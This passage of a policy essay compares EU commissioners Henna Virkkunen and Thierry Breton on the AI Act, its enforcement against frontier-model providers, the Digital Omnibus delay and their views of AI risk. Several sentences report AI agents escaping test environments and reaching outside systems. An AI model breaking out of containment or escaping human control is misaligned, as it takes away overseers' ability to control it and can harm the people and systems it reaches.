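The guidelines only give the Commission's interpretation, though, and the Code is voluntary. The binding duties fall on a "provider", which the Act defines as someone who develops a model and places it on the market. WSGR Data Advisor's *EU AI Act Enforcement Phase Begins* (2026) likewise describes the obligations as applying to models "placed on the market". A company could therefore argue that it is not the provider of a model it has not yet released. On that view, "development" in Article 55 means only that a company must have dealt with the risks of building a model by the time it releases the model. The argument would be weaker for an updated version of a model already on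 the market, because under the guidelines a provider's further work on a model belongs to the same life cycle.

A Commission official told Euronews anonymously, "We won't enforce in the testing phase." The official added that the Act becomes enforceable if a model escapes and affects the EU market, as happened with Hugging Face, which has customers in the EU. According to Euronews, the Commission compares this to a virus escaping from a laboratory.

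One weakness of this approach is that the Commission would enforce the rules only after an escape, whereas governments regulate laboratories that handle dangerous viruses before anything leaks. The Commission could also treat two developers with equally poor containment differently, depending on whether the system their agent reached had European customers. The information requests reduce these problems a little, because they cover containment in advance and a company that keeps ignoring them risks a fine. But requesting information is a weaker power than ordering a developer to improve its containment.

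Virkkunen therefore has good grounds for saying that the Act treats loss of control as a risk and can apply to agents built on models already on the market. Her claim that it covers the whole life cycle is more doubtful. Article 55 gives that claim good support, but Article 2 provides a serious argument against it, and her own officials do not plan to enforce the Act during testing unless a model gets out. The EU's courts may eventually have to decide.

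### Pacing, mandatory testing and the use of existing powers

In September, Commission President Ursula von der Leyen called for pacing the development of frontier models, and 21 countries and the Commission jointly called for mandatory testing. Virkkunen's statements are closer to the call for testing. On 9 October, a photo caption in Rhein-Zeitung's *KI-Angriffe* (2026) described her as urging companies to release their newest models only after successful safety tests.

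Pacing would slow development itself, including the internal work during which the July incidents occurred, whereas a rule that models must pass tests before release leaves a company free to start on a more powerful model the next day. Virkkunen does not appear to have publicly endorsed or rejected a slowdown. She came closest to endorsing one when she told Reuters that regulators were advising companies on how much time to allow for evaluating their models. Longer evaluations would delay some releases, but she presented the advice as help with compliance.

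The EU as an institution has used stronger language. In its statement to a United Nations meeting, EEAS's *Global Dialogue on Artificial Intelligence Governance*, it argued for cooperation to avoid a "race to the bottom" in which people pursue technological advances "at any cost". This diplomatic text does not show whether Virkkunen would support limiting the speed of development.

An open letter has urged the Commission to make full use of its existing enforcement powers. Virkkunen has repeatedly said she is ready to take all necessary steps, but a request for information is much milder than an order or a fine. On 9 October she was still assessing the companies' replies. As of 5 December 2026, the Commission does not appear to have announced any finding, order or fine as a result.

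## Risk and innovation: Virkkunen compared with Thierry Breton

Virkkunen usually argues that people and companies will adopt AI they trust, so rules that create trust also help to create a market. She seldom describes safety and innovation as a trade-off. In June 2026 she told Axios that the EU wanted to make sure "people can trust our technologies". Asked what success would look like in five years, she described stronger European AI, semiconductor, quantum and cybersecurity industries, and businesses that used their products. She also called legislation the EU's "main tool" for creating the conditions for innovation and investment.

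Early in Virkkunen's term, members of Parliament warned her that Europe must not become merely a "regulator" while China and the United States innovated, according to Agence Europe's *Henna Virkkunen defends European technological competitiveness in face of criticism*. She admitted there was no miracle solution, but proposed European cloud services, better access to data, more AI research and more capital. None of these proposals required weaker safety rules.

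The argument about trust is plausible for a hospital or a bank, which is accountable for the software it buys. It is weaker for consumers, since ChatGPT gained a huge number of users before any of the AI Act's rules applied. Virkkunen has not offered evidence that regulation increases adoption.

### The delay to the AI Act

In 2025 many of the businesses that were supposed to benefit from the rules asked the Commission to postpone them. The next large set of rules, for "high-risk" uses such as recruitment software, was due to apply on 2 August 2026, but the technical standards that companies usually follow to comply with such rules were late. These standards turn a broad duty, such as making a system accurate, into something an engineer can test.

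Agence Europe's *Henna Virkkunen does not rule out delay in implementation* reported that Poland, which then chaired meetings of EU ministers, promoted a "stop-the-clock" mechanism on 6 June 2025. Virkkunen said the EU "should not rule out postponing some parts" of the Act if standards and guidelines were not ready, according to IAPP's *A view from Brussels*. In July a European Commission spokesman seemed to rule out a delay: "There is no stop the clock. There is no grace period."

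On 23 September, Virkkunen opposed a delay but again insisted that the standards had to be ready in time, according to Bertuzzi's *EU's digital chief backs AI Act timeline, spurs standard setters* (2025). She had previously warned that delays could undermine legal certainty. On 10 November, Table.Media's *Digital Omnibus* (2025) reported that the draft package still left the Act's timetable unchanged. The next day, she announced "targeted amendments" to the Act in an interview at a technology conference in Lisbon for Euronews' *EU tech chief eyes AI Act amendments to create legal certainty* (2025). The Commission proposed the delay on 19 November.

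Virkkunen told Euronews that the standards did not yet exist and that companies needed them a year before the rules applied. Companies therefore needed them by August 2025, so the standards were already late when she backed the original timetable in September. Their absence is a good reason for a delay, but it does not explain why she changed her position that autumn. She may have hoped in September that a firm date would make the standards bodies work faster.

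Political pressure may also have played a part. Bloomberg Government's *EU Commission Could Address AI Act Concerns in Nov. 19 Package* (2025) quoted Regnier, the Commission's spokesperson, as saying the Commission was hearing concerns from industry and member states. Asked about American pressure, he replied that the EU listened to concerns but that a third country could not decide EU legislation.

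The proposal would have delayed the high-risk rules until standards and other support were available, for up to 16 months, according to the European Commission's *Simpler digital rules help EU businesses grow* (2025). In May 2026, Parliament and the member states agreed on fixed dates instead, according to SCL's *European Parliament and Council of the EU agree Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026). The law took effect on 27 July, six days before the original deadline, according to Cooley's *Digital AI Omnibus delays key deadlines, introduces new rules* (2026).

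| Duty | Original date | Date under the Omnibus |
|---|---|---|
| High-risk uses, including employment, education, biometrics, critical infrastructure and border control | 2 August 2026 | 2 December 2027 |
| High-risk AI built into products such as lifts and toys | 2 August 2027 | 2 August 2028 |
| Machine-readable labels on AI-generated content, for systems already on the market | 2 August 2026 | 2 December 2026 |
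| The same labels, for systems released from 2 August 2026 | 2 August 2026 | Unchanged |
| Duties of general-purpose model providers | 2 August 2025 | Unchanged |
| The Commission's power to enforce those duties | 2 August 2026 | Unchanged |

Lewis Silkin's *Council of the EU gives AI Omnibus final green light* (2026) reports the short extension for labels. The compliance website Tech Jacks Solutions (2026) stated that the deal did not extend the dates for general-purpose models. The Commission began enforcement on schedule. The Omnibus therefore postponed none of the duties on CBRN misuse, cyber attack or loss of control. It also expanded the AI Office's enforcement role and added new bans, according to Orrick's *EU AI Act Update* (2026). One of those bans covers apps that create fake nude images, as the title of 1848's *EU agrees to simplify AI rules to boost innovation* indicates.

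The delay did affect the dangers Virkkunen described most clearly at her 2024 hearing, because the high-risk rules for employment and education will now take effect 16 months late.

Digital-rights groups such as EDRi objected that the package could weaken oversight and postpone the high-risk rules without a clear timetable, according to EPR's *European Commission AI Act simplification package*. The fixed dates resolved the complaint about the timetable. Virkkunen argues that employers and developers cannot reliably follow rules whose technical meaning nobody has settled. That justifies some delay, but job applicants whom hiring software treats unfairly have to wait longer for protection because the standards bodies are slow.

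A French parliamentary inquiry, whose findings appear in Chatelain's *Rapport fait au nom de la commission d'enquête sur les dépendances structurelles* (2026), attacked the Commission's wider digital omnibus. Theatrum Belli's *Dépendances numériques* reports that the inquiry's members called the omnibus "an enormous gift" to big technology companies. Their main complaint was about personal data, including its use to train AI, which the Commission had addressed in a separate proposal. That complaint gives little reason to think that the delay to the AI Act weakened the rules on frontier models.

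### The G20 meeting in North Carolina

Virkkunen defended the EU's approach before a sceptical audience at the G20 innovation summit in Chapel Hill in September 2026. Michael Kratsios, the White House's science and technology director, had just launched the Carolina Principles, which urged governments not to create new AI rules or regulators. Axios reported that Elon Musk told the meeting that new things in the EU were "generally default illegal" and that this slowed progress.

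She replied that the contrast was not "so like black and white". The Next Web's *EU tech chief says AI guardrails are coming to the US anyway* also quoted her as saying that in practice the differences were "not so big". Europe regulated in advance, she argued, while in the United States protections often came through court cases and the states already had hundreds of rules. Both outlets presented this in their headlines as a prediction that American guardrails were inevitable or on their way. In the remarks they quoted, she claimed only that the two systems had similar concerns and often reached similar results. She also said the EU needed to become "easier, simpler, faster" for businesses.

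The Next Web tested her claim against a settlement in August between Meta and 51 American attorneys general. Meta agreed to pay $12.19 billion over ten years, block teenagers from Instagram and Facebook at night and limit them to two hours a day. Under European law, platforms should work towards similar protections without a lawsuit, so the example supports her claim.

It concerns social media, however, and the comparison is weaker for frontier models because courts usually act after someone has suffered harm. That may be tolerable with an addictive app, but it would be a poor way to prevent a biological attack. The American government does review some advanced models before release, under a voluntary framework that it does not plan to publish. OpenAI's Sam Altman told Axios that the process was voluntary but that his company "of course" took part.

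A company may find it hard to refuse such a request, especially after the government's export-control order against Anthropic in June. Virkkunen is therefore right that Washington shares many of Europe's concerns. But a European provider can read its duties in a published law and challenge a fine in court, while an American provider has to guess what officials will want next.

### Breton's record on AI risk

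Thierry Breton, a former French finance minister and head of the technology company Atos, was the commissioner responsible for the internal market from 2019 until he resigned in September 2024. Under him, the Commission proposed the AI Act in April 2021. At a French parliamentary hearing recorded in the Assemblée nationale's *Compte rendu n° 53* (2024), he explained that the proposal had covered only risky uses of AI. The European Parliament added the rules on very large models. The provisions Virkkunen now relies on to address loss of control were not part of Breton's original plan.

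In March 2023, more than 1,000 researchers and technology leaders signed an open letter asking laboratories to pause the training of systems more powerful than GPT-4 for six months. Breton does not appear to have answered the letter by name, but in June he rejected a pause. In *Artificial intelligence*, a statement based on a newspaper interview, Breton (2023) wrote, "Now is not the time to press the pause button." He compared AI to the early car, which had brought freedom, then accidents, then road safety rules. He argued for exploiting the advances quickly while controlling the risks.

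A shorter and graver warning had appeared on 30 May. Its signatories, who included Altman and Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind, said that reducing "the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority" (Goudarzi, 2023). EU officials announced the same day that Breton would meet Altman in San Francisco. They expected a working session on applying the AI Act, with "an in-depth discussion on datasets" (Inquirer, *EU's Breton to discuss AI rules with OpenAI CEO in June*, 2023).

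Breton does not appear to have responded publicly to the extinction statement, though Ursula von der Leyen did speak about extinction that year. In June, Breton listed the risks of AI as social scoring (rating citizens by their behaviour), systematic facial recognition, medical software trained on undisclosed data, and artificial text and images that people might take for real.

#### The AI Pact and the quarrel with OpenAI

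Breton thought the law would arrive too late. On 24 May 2023 he and Google's chief executive, Sundar Pichai, agreed to work on an AI Pact, a stopgap under which companies would voluntarily follow the Act's main provisions until it applied. Liboreiro (2023), in *'We can't afford to wait'*, reported that Breton told members of Parliament the EU had to manage the urgency, "but we must not slow down innovation either". The measures he had in mind included labelling AI systems.

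He made that clear when Altman suggested that OpenAI might leave Europe if it could not comply. Breton wrote on Twitter that there was "no point in attempting blackmail" (Malay Mail, 2023). He told Reuters that the rules protected citizens' security and well-being and "cannot be bargained" (carried by Rappler). Altman soon said he had no plans to leave. After their meeting in June, Breton called himself "the enforcer" and predicted that no company would leave, because none could afford to lose the European market (Mc Mahon and Liboreiro, 2023, *'No one will leave' the EU market because of new AI rules*).

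#### The dispute over foundation models

That autumn, France, Germany and Italy wanted lighter rules for foundation models, and the European start-ups Mistral AI and Aleph Alpha lobbied for them. Breton told *La Tribune* in November that Mistral was defending "its business today, and not the general interest". He said OpenAI was defending its own interests too.

Accounts differ on who won. Corporate Europe Observatory (2024), which campaigns against corporate lobbying, wrote that the two start-ups "tipped the scales", while GZERO Media's *France puts the AI in laissez-faire* called France's attempt to weaken the Act unsuccessful. The final law supports GZERO Media on the main point, because it has binding duties for every general-purpose model and stricter ones for the most capable. Lobbying may still have made those duties lighter.

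Breton celebrated the deal on 8 December. Breton (2023), in *Statement by Commissioner Breton*, called the Act "a launchpad for EU startups and researchers" and praised its "binding but balanced" rules for large models. He mentioned systemic risks but did not say what they were. He blamed companies "backed by non-EU countries" for trying to discourage the EU from legislating, but did not mention the EU governments that had just resisted part of the law.

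#### Since leaving office

On 15 April 2026 Breton testified under oath to the French inquiry into digital dependence (Assemblée nationale, *Compte rendu n° 26*, 2026). He argued that there could be "no innovation without trust", and said that people who claim America innovates while Europe regulates are "useful idiots" for the technology giants. He thought AI needed "a little" regulation but would bring enormous benefits. His examples of risk were much the same as in 2023: social scoring, recruitment, health data, autonomous driving and the use of artists' work. He also worried about jobs and a possible investment bubble.

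Breton was scathing about the Omnibus, which he considered "more ideological than functional". He said he had never seen lawmakers reopen laws so soon, before anyone could measure their effects. He said some journalists suspected the Commission of making concessions, but declined to say whether they were right. He had a personal stake in the subject, since the US government had barred him from the country in December 2025 over his part in the EU's digital rules.

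### Where the two commissioners differ

Virkkunen and Breton differ most clearly in the risks they name. Breton spoke about uses of AI that invade privacy, discriminate or deceive. Virkkunen at first named much the same risks, but since 2026 she has also discussed models that find software flaws, break out of test environments or escape human control. Breton has talked about cybersecurity too, but in other contexts. In April 2024 he described AI as a way to detect attacks early, and two years later he warned that computer chips could let attackers in. Neither has said much about CBRN misuse.

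In 2023 Breton wrote that "the majority of applications using AI are risk-free", and Virkkunen told Parliament almost the same thing in 2024. By July 2026 she was warning of risks "on an entirely new scale", and in her Yle interview that August she treated loss of control as a serious security risk. Breton has not used comparable language, in office or since. Neither has publicly estimated how likely a catastrophe is.

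Virkkunen and Breton largely agree on law and voluntary commitments. Breton contrasted the Act's enforceable rules with "the many voluntary frameworks around the world" and used the AI Pact to fill the gap until the Act's rules applied. Virkkunen defends the same binding duties and has a voluntary Code to help companies meet them. She goes further than Breton in calling for global rules on loss of control, but she is relying on guidance and negotiation for access to restricted models.

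Virkkunen and Breton both say that regulation helps innovation by providing "legal certainty". Breton used the phrase in 2023 to argue for passing the Act quickly. Virkkunen used it first to argue against delaying the Act and later for changing it. The phrase can support all three positions because companies want both to know the rules and to have time to meet them. Virkkunen accepts more openly than Breton that the rules as written can burden businesses. Breton's claim that the Act would be a launchpad remains unproven. Europe's continuing dependence on American models does not refute it, since the Commission could not enforce the model rules until August 2026.

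### The person and the moment

The change in how Virkkunen talks about risk is the best evidence that timing explains much of her difference from Breton on the subject. In November 2024, before Mythos and the agent incidents, she sounded a lot like Breton in 2023. She became more specific about dangerous models once she had cases to deal with and was about to gain the power to act on them.

Breton's circumstances encouraged a different emphasis. It made sense to present a law about uses of AI as good for business, because he had to get it through Parliament and 27 governments, some of which feared for their own start-ups. But he had also been warned of the dangers, since the heads of leading laboratories had signed the extinction statement weeks before he met one of them. Another commissioner might have asked in public what they were afraid of, but Breton's public remarks around the meeting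 were about compliance and watermarks.

Breton's 2026 testimony is weak evidence that he worries less about such dangers. He did not mention them, even though he testified in the month Anthropic announced Mythos. But the inquiry was about digital dependence, nobody asked him about catastrophic risk, and the agent incidents happened three months later.

Their disagreement over the Omnibus also comes partly from their different roles. Breton was defending laws he had helped to write and no longer had to make work. In office, he could be flexible about deadlines when he doubted that an industry was ready. He told the French Assembly in 2024 that he had wanted the ban on new combustion-engine cars to start in 2040 rather than 2035. He might well have resisted a delay to the AI Act had he still been in office, but his criticism after leaving does not prove it.

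Personality probably matters most in the two commissioners' manner. Breton accused companies of blackmail and enjoyed the role of enforcer. Virkkunen declines to name the companies she is questioning. Grobe reports in *EU Commissioner Virkkunen urges US to respect EU digital rules* that in January 2026, a month after the visa ban on Breton, she said democracies could handle differences over their rules "with respect".

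Virkkunen has a practical reason for restraint that Breton lacked. Breton was confident because he believed no company could afford to leave Europe. In 2026, Anthropic showed that a company can stay in the European market and still withhold its most powerful model from most Europeans. Virkkunen needs such companies to cooperate so that European defenders can use their models.
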